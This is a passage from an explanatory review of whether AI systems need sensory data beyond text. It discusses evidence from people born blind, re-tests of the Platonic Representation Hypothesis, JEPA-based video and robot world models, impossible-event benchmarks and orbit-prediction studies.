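Most of the data in a video is redundant, since one frame of Anna's kitchen looks almost exactly like the next. When Fridman said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that language is already compressed, LeCun agreed that it might contain more information for its size than video, but replied that redundancy is what makes it possible to learn without labels.

Without labels, a network learns by predicting a hidden part of a recording, and it can succeed only if that part depends on the visible part. Coin tosses don't depend on each other, so a network can't learn to predict one from the rest. But if a video shows a glass falling for five frames, its position in the sixth follows from the first five, and a network that predicts it well has to capture something about how things fall.

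This is a good answer to the charge that redundant data is worthless, but it doesn't make byte count a good measure of how much data can teach. A week-long video of a blank wall is extremely redundant and teaches almost nothing. The amount of useful regularity in a recording matters more than its size, and nobody has measured that amount for a child's first four years. Text is also redundant, which is why next-word prediction works. If a stored character takes 8 bits and carries 1 bit of information, seven-eighths of the file is predictable in principle.

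Redundancy also hasn't made video easy to learn from. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun says he expected prediction to succeed with video, which turned out to be much harder, and was surprised by how well it worked for text. He blames the attempt to predict every pixel. His alternative, JEPA, predicts representations instead.

### People born blind

People born blind receive none of the data in LeCun's calculation, yet they reason, plan and converse as sighted people do. According to *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* (2021), their concepts strongly resemble those of sighted people, including concepts of things people usually learn about by sight. They may even understand grammatically difficult sentences better than sighted people do.

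Blind people's knowledge of appearance is extensive but has gaps. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) describes a study in which Kim and colleagues compared how blind and sighted people categorise animals by size, colour, shape and texture. Both groups judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows. In a study by Connolly and colleagues, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately but didn't use colour to sort them into groups.

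*Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants expressed words through silent gestures. Blind people gestured less often than sighted people for animals and for objects that people don't handle, but the two groups didn't differ for objects that people handle.

These findings are strong evidence against the idea that intelligence requires 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data, but much weaker evidence against grounding, because blind people still have their other senses and the gesture experiment suggests that touch makes a difference.

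### What text contains that sensors miss

A camera in Anna's kitchen records the Sun moving past the window but does not show that the Earth is turning. Text is more informative about the Earth's motion. Gordon and Van Durme used a program to extract general claims from a large collection of writing, and it found 327 statements that the Earth may revolve around the Sun and 126 that the Sun may revolve around the Earth. The more frequent claim is correct in this case, but Gordon and Van Durme warn against trusting such counts in general.

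LeCun uses the same astronomical example to make a different point, that intelligence depends on finding the right representation of what you observe. In LeCun and Manyika, he notes that some planets seem to move backwards across the sky, which is hard to explain until you assume that the Earth orbits the Sun too. People found this representation through observation, but they relied on records that astronomers wrote over many centuries.

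Nobody can see an atom unaided, but instruments can detect atoms, and sensor data isn't limited to what human senses register. LeCun gives the example of the Airbus A380, whose 25,000 sensors take thousands of readings a second, far more than anyone could describe in writing. Still, instrument readings don't contain the concept of an atom. Scientists had to invent it, and a model that learns from text gets it ready-made.

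There are no recordings of most of history. Physical remains survive, but what people argued about, promised or believed is preserved mainly in writing. Other people's minds are also hard to observe directly, and no camera would show that Anna's glass was a wedding present. Text also combines the experience of millions of people, while the child in LeCun's calculation has only its own experience, from four years in a few places.

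On the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun said that a system combining language with an understanding of the physical world would obviously win. But he objects to combining them too early, because researchers then use language as a crutch for vision systems that haven't learned how the world works.

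## What text-trained models know about the physical world

Writers leave out much of what happens in a kitchen, but a network trained on text can sometimes infer what they omitted. Researchers test this either by asking a model questions and comparing its answers with people's, or by comparing its representations with those of a network that learned from images. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* explains the second approach. If grounded and ungrounded representations of the same concepts don't differ measurably, there is little reason to claim that grounding matters to how well a model explains human behaviour.

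A good result can be misleading because many facts about the physical world also appear in writing. It therefore helps to consider what result each experiment would have produced if the model had learned only people's descriptions.

### Maps and colours inside language models

A linear probe is a simple formula for reading a fact off a network's representation. To look for latitude, a researcher feeds city names into a language model, records the list of numbers that each name produces at one of the network's layers, and fits a constant and one weight for each position in the list. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, then adds the results and the constant. If Cairo's representation were (2, 1), weights of 10 and 15 and a constant of −5 would give the correct latitude, 30 degrees north. Real representations contain thousands of numbers, and that many weights could fit a short list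 of cities by luck, so the researcher tests the probe on cities it wasn't fitted to.

If the probe succeeds, the representation contains information about latitude that simple arithmetic can extract, but the model may not use it when answering a question. Researchers can test whether the model uses it by shifting the representation in the direction the probe found and seeing whether the output changes.

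Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) used linear probes to recover coordinates in space and time from language models. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) lists this work alongside similar findings on the state of a board game and the sentiment of a text. But a model that had learned only descriptions should also contain a map, because people write down which city is north of another, how long the drive takes and which countries share a border, and enough distances determine a map apart from its orientation. The finding shows that text can convey spatial layout, but not that a model knows the layout of places nobody has described, such as Anna's table.

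In the best-known result on colour, Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that the distances between colour words in language models closely matched the distances people perceive between the colours, and that the match improved in larger models. Huh, Cheung and colleagues reproduced the finding in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), and obtained roughly the same arrangement from photographs by counting how often colours occur near each other.

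This is consistent with the finding by Paik and colleagues that text-trained models were poor at judging the typical colours of objects. A model can place orange between red and yellow without knowing that bananas are usually yellow.

### Do text models and image models converge?

Huh and colleagues proposed that the colour result is one case of a general pattern, in which networks that learn from different data are converging on the same statistical model of reality. This hypothesis is the most direct challenge to the claim that AI needs sensor data. They named it after Plato's allegory of the cave because text and images would both be partial views of the same world, like the shadows from which Plato's prisoners know it. If so, they write, a language model would acquire some visual grounding without receiving an image, and the main advantage of paired images and text might be that a model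 learns from fewer examples.

Huh and colleagues tested the hypothesis by comparing neighbours, because the models' representations are lists of numbers with different lengths and no common units. They took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the 10 other images whose representations were closest in a vision model. For its caption, they found the 10 closest captions in a language model. The score is the share of neighbours common to both sets, averaged over all the image-caption pairs. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01.

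Language models that were better at predicting text scored higher, but the best score was only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a major difference that still needed explaining.

They also gave a mathematical argument for convergence. Some networks learn to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. With enough data, the similarity that such a network assigns to observations *a* and *b* approaches, up to a constant,

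log [ P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*)) ],

where P(*a*, *b*) is the probability that they occur together. Suppose that a glass falls in 1% of scenes, a glass shatters in 1%, and both happen in 0.5%. They occur together 50 times as often as they would by chance, and the natural logarithm of 50 is about 3.9. If every event has exactly one picture and one sentence, the pictures occur together as often as the sentences do, so an image network and a text network arrive at the same similarities.

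The argument depends on this one-to-one match. Huh and colleagues accept that it fails for the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, which words can't fully describe, and for "I believe in the freedom of speech", which no picture conveys. Reporting bias is a further problem, because people write about murders more often than breathing. The probabilities in text therefore differ from those in the world, and a network that learned the text perfectly would still be wrong about how often things happen.

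### The re-tests of 2025 and 2026

*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) supports the hypothesis, reporting that vision and language models agree even on subtle distinctions that match human judgements. Later studies examined how this agreement is measured.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger networks can score as more similar for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so two 12-layer networks offer 144 chances of a good match and two 40-layer networks offer 1,600. Longer representations also inflate some measures. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by measuring how high the scores remained after they shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their images. After this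 correction, the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of the data largely disappeared. The text and image models still agreed on which items are close to each other, though not on how close.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) objected that 1,024 images are too few to measure how closely vision and language models agree. If the collection contains only one other car, both models will choose it as the first car's nearest neighbour. In a larger collection, the vision model may choose a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model chooses a caption about the same make of car. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million images, the agreement score for the 10 nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of image models and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in large collections, so size alone doesn't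 explain the drop. When they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the collection, agreement between text and images stayed stable. The models therefore share broad categories but arrange the members of a category differently.

Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the original trend had continued. Across 55 language models, they found that recent models with higher scores on reasoning and knowledge tests no longer aligned better with vision. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) traces much of this to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and alignment with vision was 0.46 with Wikipedia's short, noisy captions and 0.66 with careful human-written descriptions. Shortening those descriptions to a tenth of their length barely weakened the trend. With good captions, the neighbour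 score rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same type. But these tests also used only about a thousand images, so they too measure agreement on broad categories.

Models that had learned only descriptions would produce roughly this result, since captions mostly name the kind of thing in the picture. When Koepke and colleagues used captions of up to 500 words, agreement rose with caption length but leveled off at 100 to 250 words, still well below the agreement between two vision models. But low agreement doesn't prove that the language model lacks the information. It could represent the angle of the car well but weight the make more heavily.

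Changing how a model learns from text can also make its representations more similar to those of vision models. Balestriero and LeCun (2026) proved in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* that, under idealised conditions, JEPAs trained separately on text and images learn the same representation apart from a rotation. The main condition is that each network learns from pairs of observations of the same scene, such as two captions or two photographs. Next-word prediction instead pairs the beginning of a document with its continuation, and the two also share the writer's choice of words. Balestriero and LeCun trained a text JEPA with 109 million parameters on the texts that accompany 940 million web images. Its neighbour score was 0.184, compared with 0.154 for a language model with 72 billion parameters.

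LeCun is the best-known critic of learning from text, yet this result suggests that text contains more visual structure than ordinary language models extract. It is also relevant to the prediction that a text-trained model would need few labelled examples to connect its words to images. Balestriero and LeCun found the rotation without any labelled pairs, by comparing the shapes of the two sets of representations. The system's top five guesses included the correct category of a photograph 64% of the time, out of 100 categories, compared with 5% for random guessing. However, the training used the fact that two texts describe the same scene, which text doesn't usually state. As before, a test with 100 categories is weak evidence about fine detail.

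### Getting a text model to describe what it would see

These comparisons mostly use the representation that a model forms while reading a caption. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, let the model continue writing before comparing its representations. They gave captions to Qwen3, a family of models trained only on text, with an instruction to imagine seeing or hearing the scene. After the model wrote 128 tokens, the instruction to see had moved its representations closer to those of a vision model and further from those of a sound model. The instruction to hear had the opposite effect.

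For example, one caption was just the name of a dish, "Nasi goreng Pattaya". Without an instruction, the model wrote about the dish's origin, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a Sri Lankan lizard and a cultural centre in South Korea. When asked to imagine seeing the dish, the model wrote about fried rice, an omelette and sauce, and the caption's nearest neighbours were other foods.

Wang and colleagues then removed the sensory words from the model's writing, and alignment fell. Adding random visual words to the captions also lowered alignment, so the details have to suit the scene. In a separate test, a text-trained model answered 2,334 yes-or-no questions about pictures using only their captions. Asking it to imagine seeing each picture raised its accuracy from 64.78% to 67.14%.

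The word "perceive" in the title is too strong. The model had read what the dish looks like and described it when asked, which a model that had learned only descriptions would also do. Still, the experiment shows that a model can contain visual knowledge that a simple measurement misses, so a low score on one test may reflect how researchers asked the question.

### Text that prepares a model for images

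Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, studied which kinds of text help a model most when it later receives images. They ran more than 100 experiments, mostly on models with 3 billion parameters. They trained each model on a particular mixture of text, then connected it to a vision encoder, a network that turns images into vectors, and trained the combination on captions and questions about pictures.

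Descriptions of the visible world helped, but a small amount was enough. Reasoning text (code, mathematics and scientific writing) continued to improve performance until it made up about three-quarters of the text. The best mixture contained about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description. Reasoning text mainly improved tasks such as counting objects or solving visual puzzles, and this held for three different vision encoders. Recognising what is in a picture depended more on the encoder and on later training with images. When Han and colleagues removed perception questions from the training data, performance fell most on reading text and charts and on general questions about pictures.

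The effects were small. Average scores for the mixtures ranged from 30.7% to 32.7%, and every run used the same random seed, so we can't tell how much of that range is due to chance. In a larger test on a trillion tokens, a mixture with more reasoning text scored 38.64%, against 37.32% for one designed for language tasks. Increasing the share of code from 0% to 100% raised the proportion of logically sound explanations only from 4.52% to 9.52%.

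The division between reasoning and perception is more convincing than the exact percentages because it appeared in several kinds of experiment. We would also expect it if text had taught the models to reason about described objects but not to find them in an image.

### Where models' answers differ from people's

The most direct evidence of a gap between models and people comes from asking both the same questions about words. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings of about 4,442 words from four models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini) with existing ratings from thousands of people. Some questions covered emotion or how easy a word is to imagine. Others covered how much people experience what the word refers to through a particular sense or by moving a particular part of the body.

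Xu and colleagues checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with each other. The table shows how often they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

| Type of question | Example for "flower" | GPT-4 | All four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not about senses or movement | How arousing is it? | 7 of 7 | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | How much do you experience it by smelling? | 4 of 6 | 4 of 24 |
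| Motor | How much do you experience it through actions of the torso? | 2 of 5 | 2 of 20 |

This is the pattern to expect if models learned only from descriptions, because people often write about whether something is exciting and hardly ever about what their torso does when they encounter a flower. The four models are now old, however, and *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a study in which Wu, Conde and colleagues substantially improved models' sensorimotor ratings by training them further on some of the human ratings. The models needed no camera or body to improve, since the ratings are only numbers attached to words. The test measures what a model knows about human experience, so a model could give perfect ratings and still be unable to predict how far Anna's glass would slide.

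Chlapanis and colleagues found a large gap for abstract words too. They asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, for four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. They sorted the answers into sensory and motor content, emotions and other internal states, social content, and associations between words. For each category, they compared how often people and models used it for each noun. The correlation never exceeded 0.38, while two groups of people would reach about 0.97. Larger models didn't reliably do better.

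When Chlapanis and colleagues instead asked for ratings on named dimensions, the best model came within about 0.1 of the human level, and larger models did better. In two models, they also found internal features that track sensorimotor and social content. Strengthening these features made the models generate more properties of that kind. The models therefore contain much more information about these dimensions than their output shows when they aren't asked about them.

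This second gap is a weaker argument for sensors than it may seem. The models mentioned emotions and internal states much less often than people did and relied more on word associations, while their overall frequency of sensory and motor content was closer to the human range. A camera in Anna's kitchen wouldn't record how it feels to be treated unjustly. Chlapanis and colleagues also found that multimodality didn't close the gap.

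### What changes when a model receives images

In the study by Xu and colleagues, models trained on images as well as text agreed more closely with people on visual questions. They also agreed more closely on related questions, such as how something feels to the touch, so learning from one sense may help with another. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in more than its access to images, so comparing the two can't show how much of the improvement came from the images.

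Having images also doesn't guarantee that a model uses them well. Xie and Alanwar gave six vision-language models images and text that disagreed. An ideal observer would weight each source in proportion to its reliability, defined as one divided by the variance of its errors. For example, if the error variance in estimating a glass's height is 1 for the image and 4 for the text, the image should get four-fifths of the weight. When reliability changed, the models adjusted in the right direction, but only 11% to 82% as much as the ideal observer would. Many answers just copied the text.

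In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) investigated how a network learns to link a word to a scene. They trained small networks from scratch on transcripts of conversations with children, which include notes about what was happening. Each word had one code in the notes and another in speech, so the network started with no information linking "horse" in a note to "horse" in speech.

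Wu and colleagues then tested 100 nouns. In one example, the note describes a child who painted a picture of a horse, and the child's sentence begins "my favorite animal is the". The researchers measured the network's surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct word. With training, surprisal fell when the note mentioned the right object and stayed high when it mentioned another. Early in training, how often the two codes had appeared near each other explained much of this effect. It explained less later, even as the effect kept growing.

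The link depended on a few attention heads, components that move information from one position in the input to another. These heads were mostly in the seventh and eighth of the network's 12 layers and carried information from the note's "horse" to the point where the network predicted the spoken word. Disabling about seven of them raised average surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62, which roughly halves the probability of the correct word. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect.

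Because the notes are text, this part of the study shows only that a network can connect two vocabularies. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it can be viewed as research on connecting symbols to other symbols, so they repeated the experiment with photographs and dialogues about them, using a vision model trained only on images. For comparison, they used software to repaint the part of the photograph that contained the object. The effect persisted but was smaller, and similar heads were responsible. Disabling those heads raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, while disabling random heads raised it to 8.11.

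A network trained only on descriptions couldn't have produced the result with photographs, because it couldn't have connected image data to words. When the network received photographs and dialogue together, ordinary next-word prediction was enough to form that connection. The connection still depended on people talking about what was in each picture, which a camera running in an empty kitchen wouldn't record.

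## Learning from video by predicting what happens next

A network can learn from video, even of an empty kitchen, by predicting each frame from the ones before it. However, the earlier frames rarely determine exactly what comes next, and simple ways of predicting pixels handle this uncertainty badly.

### Why predicted pixels blur

Suppose Anna's glass is wobbling at the edge of the table, and glasses in this position fall half the time. Take one pixel in the middle of the glass, whose brightness a second later will be 1 if the glass is still there and 0 if it has fallen. If the network predicts brightness *p* and training penalises the squared error, the average penalty is

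½(1 − *p*)² + ½*p*².

Predicting 1 or 0 gives an average penalty of 0.5, while predicting 0.5 gives 0.25. Training pushes every pixel of the glass towards 0.5, so the network produces a half-transparent glass that never occurs in reality. In The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, LeCun gives the example of a camera panning across a room. The network can't determine what will come into view, so it predicts a blurry average.

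Language models avoid this problem because they give "fell" and "stayed" separate probabilities. Doing the same for pictures would mean listing every possible picture, and even a 16-by-16 grid of black or white pixels allows about 10⁷⁷ of them.

Diffusion models, a common type of image and video generator, avoid the blur in another way. They start with random noise and gradually remove it, so each run produces one possible future instead of the average. The blur is therefore a good argument against predicting pixels by minimising squared error, but not against generating video. The disadvantage of diffusion models, as Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics*, is that each predicted step requires several passes through the network.

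LeCun also objects that most pixels aren't worth predicting. If you drop a bottle of water, you know it will fall and may splash, but not where each droplet will go. This is why he prefers JEPAs, which predict representations.

### How a JEPA learns

V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, is the best-known JEPA for video. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe its training:

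1. Software cuts a short clip into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and two frames, and removes some of them.
2. An encoder turns the remaining blocks into vectors.
3. A second network, the predictor, receives these vectors and the positions of the missing blocks. It outputs a vector for each missing block.
4. A slowly changing copy of the encoder processes the complete clip and produces the target vectors.
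5. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce the absolute difference between the predicted and target vectors.

Training also changes the encoder, which can learn to leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the positions of the leaves on a tree. But it can also learn to leave out important information that is hard to predict. Suppose one number in the representation is +1 if Anna's glass falls and −1 if it stays, and both are equally likely. With a squared-error penalty, the best single prediction is 0, which averages the two outcomes just as a blurry frame does. The encoder could reduce the error by dropping that number, but the model would then no longer represent whether the glass fell. *VJEPA* (2026), which is distinct from the original V-JEPA, addresses this by predicting a probability distribution over future representations instead of a single one.

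A more extreme failure is called collapse. If the encoder gives every clip the same vector, the predictor only has to repeat that vector, and the error is zero even though the network has learned nothing. Researchers have several ways to prevent this:

- V-JEPA 2 uses the slowly changing copy from step 4. Its settings are a running average of the encoder's past settings, and training doesn't adjust the targets directly to match the predictions.
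- Contrastive methods push the vectors of unrelated examples apart.
- A method called VICReg requires each number in the vector to vary between examples and discourages different numbers from carrying the same information.
- Some systems use an encoder that somebody has already trained and keep it fixed. It can't collapse, but the model is limited to what that encoder represents.

The first method works well in practice, but Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, note that researchers have a limited theoretical understanding of why. Their own model uses a loss with only two terms:

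loss = prediction error + λ × SIGReg.

SIGReg projects the vectors onto 1,024 random directions and measures how much the distribution of values along each direction differs from a bell curve. If the encoder gave every frame the same vector, each distribution would be a single spike, and the penalty would be large. The penalty's weight λ, usually 0.1, is the only setting that needs careful tuning, compared with six in the closest earlier method. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves that a similar method recovers the true variables of certain idealised worlds, apart from a rotation.

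### From internet video to a robot arm

Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video and a million images. They then trained a small additional network on labelled examples and tested whether the system could predict what a person in a cooking video would do one second later. Its five best guesses included the right action 39.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system.

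Internet video doesn't record the commands a robot would need. Assran and colleagues therefore kept the encoder fixed and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm operated by people remotely. The recordings included failures and had no labels for the task or success. For each pair of frames, the predictor received seven numbers describing how the gripper had moved, turned, and opened or closed.

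A person gives the system a picture of the goal, such as a cup in its new position. The model predicts the representation that would result from each of 800 random movements, and the system measures how far each prediction is from the representation of the goal. It then samples new movements similar to those that came closest and repeats the process. After ten rounds, the robot performs the resulting movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the search starts again. LeCun considers this kind of planning essential. In Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he argues that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcomes of their actions, and that this might make them dangerous.

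Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two labs that didn't appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a vision-language-action model that imitates recorded robot movements, and with Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, which they adapted to predict the results of robot actions.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 (two labs) | Octo (two labs) | Cosmos (one lab) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% |
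| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% | 20% |
| Move a held cup | 75% | 15% | not tested |
| Move a held box | 75% | 70% | not tested |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% | 0% |

These are impressive results for so little robot data, but each lab ran only ten trials per task, so 65% means 13 successes out of 20. For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers supplied two intermediate pictures, one of the gripper holding the object and one of the object near its destination. The system therefore didn't have to work out that it must grasp a cup before moving it. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand until one worked well.

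The comparison with Cosmos partly reflects speed. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to choose each movement, while Cosmos took four minutes and considered only a tenth as many candidates. Slow planning is a disadvantage for a robot, but it doesn't show that Cosmos had learned less about cups.

### What the 2026 models add

LeWorldModel is much smaller than V-JEPA 2, with 15 million parameters. It trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours and plans in less than a second. Its success rate at pushing a block into position in a simulation was 18% higher than the closest earlier JEPA's. It did worse than its rivals at the simplest task, moving between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suggest that the two-room world varies too little for the model's representations of it to fill a bell curve in many dimensions.

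The encoders in LeWorldModel and the robot version of V-JEPA 2 process one frame at a time. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) proves that a target based on a single frame can't contain velocity. For example, a picture of a glass in mid-air looks the same whether the glass is rising or falling. A predictor that receives several past frames can estimate velocity, but a planner that compares the prediction with one goal picture can't determine whether the glass should be moving or at rest. The paper solves this by representing position and motion separately, which also improved planning.

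*Orca* (2026) lists two other successors. V-JEPA 2.1 represents detail and interactions better, and Causal-JEPA hides whole objects instead of blocks of pixels during training.

Villar-Corrales and colleagues at Meta trained a JEPA on sound as well as video. It uses one encoder for both and learns to predict each from the other in half-second segments, so the sound of a glass shattering helps it learn what the broken glass looks like. They then trained a world model on about 100,000 hours of video with sound and adapted it to navigate simulated houses. When the goal was a picture of a place more than nine seconds away, it planned a successful route 39.6% of the time, compared with at most 26.9% for diffusion models. When the goal was a sound, it succeeded 19.1% of the time, compared with at most 5%.

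This study provides good evidence that watching video helps a system learn to act. A smaller version reached only 27.8% of goals two seconds away without the video training, while the same design reached 77.6% of goals four seconds away with it.

The model still rarely reached goals in other rooms. It reached 1.7% of those between 5 and 10 metres away, while a system trained by trial and error in the simulator reached about a quarter. When the researchers replaced the model's estimates of how good each plan was with perfect ones, the same planner reached 46.5%, so the model's predictions were a bigger problem than the search.

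### Models that generate scenes

Other developers want the model to produce pictures of the world it predicts. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, released in 2025, generates a scene as a user explores it. Marble, from the startup World Labs, and Tencent's HY-World 2.0 create explorable scenes from text or images.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded World Labs and runs it, divides world models by what they do. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026), in *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a policy brief that Li co-wrote, describe her three categories:

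- A renderer produces images or video, such as a clip of Anna's glass falling.
- A simulator keeps track of the underlying state, such as the glass's shape, weight and position, and calculates how it changes.
- A planner produces actions, such as the movement of a robot hand that would catch the glass.

In these terms, the robot version of V-JEPA 2 is mainly a planner, and it never has to generate an image of the cup. Zhang and colleagues consider renderers the most commercially mature category and planners the least. They also note that some new models blur these categories by learning to render, simulate and act within a single network.

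The main weakness of renderers is that developers optimise them to look plausible, so a generated building can look solid even if its structure would not stand up. Scenes in Genie 3 stayed coherent for only a few minutes before objects began to shift or vanish, though by July 2026 some newer models stayed consistent for longer. Zhang and colleagues suggest testing whether an agent can move an object, leave, and find it in the same place when it returns. Errors in a generated world matter most when people use it to train or test another system, which would inherit them.

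An advantage of generated videos is that people can inspect them. The Physics-IQ test has models continue recordings of real events, then compares their videos with what really happened. VideoPhy-2 separately scores whether a video shows the requested action and whether it obeys physical common sense. *SPAR* (2026) combines video generation with a predictive world model, using the model to score generated videos and then checking the selected ones with such tests.

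### Impossible events

Psychologists study what infants know about objects by showing them impossible events, such as a toy vanishing behind a screen, and measuring how long they look. Researchers test video models similarly, by showing them a possible and an impossible version of the same scene and checking whether the model's prediction error, called surprise, is larger for the impossible one. Random guessing would pick the impossible version 50% of the time.

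*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a demanding version with 1,416 realistic computer-generated videos. It tests whether models expect objects to continue existing when hidden, keep their shape, move along continuous paths, and not pass through each other. Each scene has four videos. In one scene, a ball rolls down a path with or without a brick in the way, and its course either changes or doesn't. An unchanged course is impossible only when the brick is there, so a model can't succeed just by recognising one kind of movement.

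The table compares accuracy on this test with accuracy on the original, simpler IntPhys.

| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | not reported | 96.4% |

The models' scores on IntPhys 2 are slightly inflated, because Bordes and colleagues usually ran each model about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result. The high scores on the original test are also doubtful, because Villar-Corrales and colleagues found that rendering had introduced a shortcut into its videos. On a rebuilt version without the shortcut, the best models they evaluated, including V-JEPA 2, scored only about 71%. The Next Web reports LeCun's claim that his company's video models already detect impossible events. These results mean that claim needs qualifying.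 Models of this type do better than chance in simple scenes, but their published scores for complex scenes are far below people's.

LeWorldModel's results also depend on the kind of violation. Its prediction error rose significantly when objects suddenly jumped to another place in all three simulated worlds that Maes and colleagues tried, but the rise wasn't statistically significant when an object suddenly changed colour. A glass that turns from blue to red is also very strange, so the model may have learned to mostly ignore colour.

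A correct answer can also come from the wrong part of the picture. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked where and when each violation became visible, then compared the error there with the usual measure, the error over the whole prediction. One model's accuracy at detecting broken paths was about 80% by the usual measure but only 54% at the violation. A larger model's accuracy rose from about 68% to 73%. Averaging over the whole prediction can therefore understate or overstate what a model knows.

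Newer tests include leading chatbots. In IntPhys-X, by Villar-Corrales and colleagues, a model has to match a sound to the right video, or a video to the right sound, for example by counting drum strikes or judging what an object is made of. Their JEPA averaged 65.5% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 65.3%, compared with 94.8% for people. Low frame rates may explain part of the gap, since some models receive only a few frames a second. When people saw two frames a second instead of 30, their accuracy at judging whether sound and picture were in time fell from 95% to 72%.

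Gemini identified materials correctly in 79% of real recordings, but in only 58.5% of synthetic pairs that differed only in material. Villar-Corrales and colleagues suspect that it relies on memorized sounds of familiar objects instead of inferring the material from the video and audio. In the hardest task, models had to track a ball hidden under one of several cups from the sounds of the cups moving. No model did better than chance, while people were right 84% of the time.

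### Video from a child's point of view

If children learn physics by watching, video from their point of view might be better training data than internet clips. The best-known study using such video is about learning words. Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a network to match images with speech, using 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months and transcripts of what people said nearby. Given a word and four pictures, the network chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This is strong evidence that a network can link words to objects without an enormous dataset, but this network learned from transcribed speech as well as images.

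Results on physics are much weaker. Xu and Cai trained a version of V-JEPA on BabyView, a collection of 868 hours of video from cameras worn by children aged 6 to 36 months. By the end of training, the model's accuracy was still near 50% on one impossible-event test and around 55% on the original IntPhys. Its prediction errors at the violations of physics had grown in the cases it got right, but it didn't get many more cases right.

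This doesn't show that children's experience is poor training data. The collection covers only about 5% of the 16,000 waking hours in LeCun's calculation. Xu and Cai's network was smaller than the models trained on internet video, which processed at least 100 times as many clips. The network also receives only images, whereas a child who drops a spoon has decided to let go and feels it leave the hand.

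### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

The clearest evidence that accurate prediction doesn't require a correct model comes from a study of simulated planetary orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 10 million sequences of planets' positions as they moved around a sun. The positions were given at regular intervals, much as a perfect instrument would record them, with no human descriptions. On new solar systems, the network's predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

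Vafa and colleagues then tested whether it had learned Newton's law of gravity, which says that the force between two bodies is proportional to

*m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. They trained the network further on examples of the correct forces and had it predict the rest. A network that had already worked out gravity should find this easy, but the predictions were poor. When they used software to find the formula that best described its predictions, they got nonsense such as cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law.

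They found something similar in the board game Othello. Networks that almost always predicted legal moves often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. The networks had learned little beyond what they needed to predict the next move.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, reply that the network's design was to blame. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors wouldn't build up.

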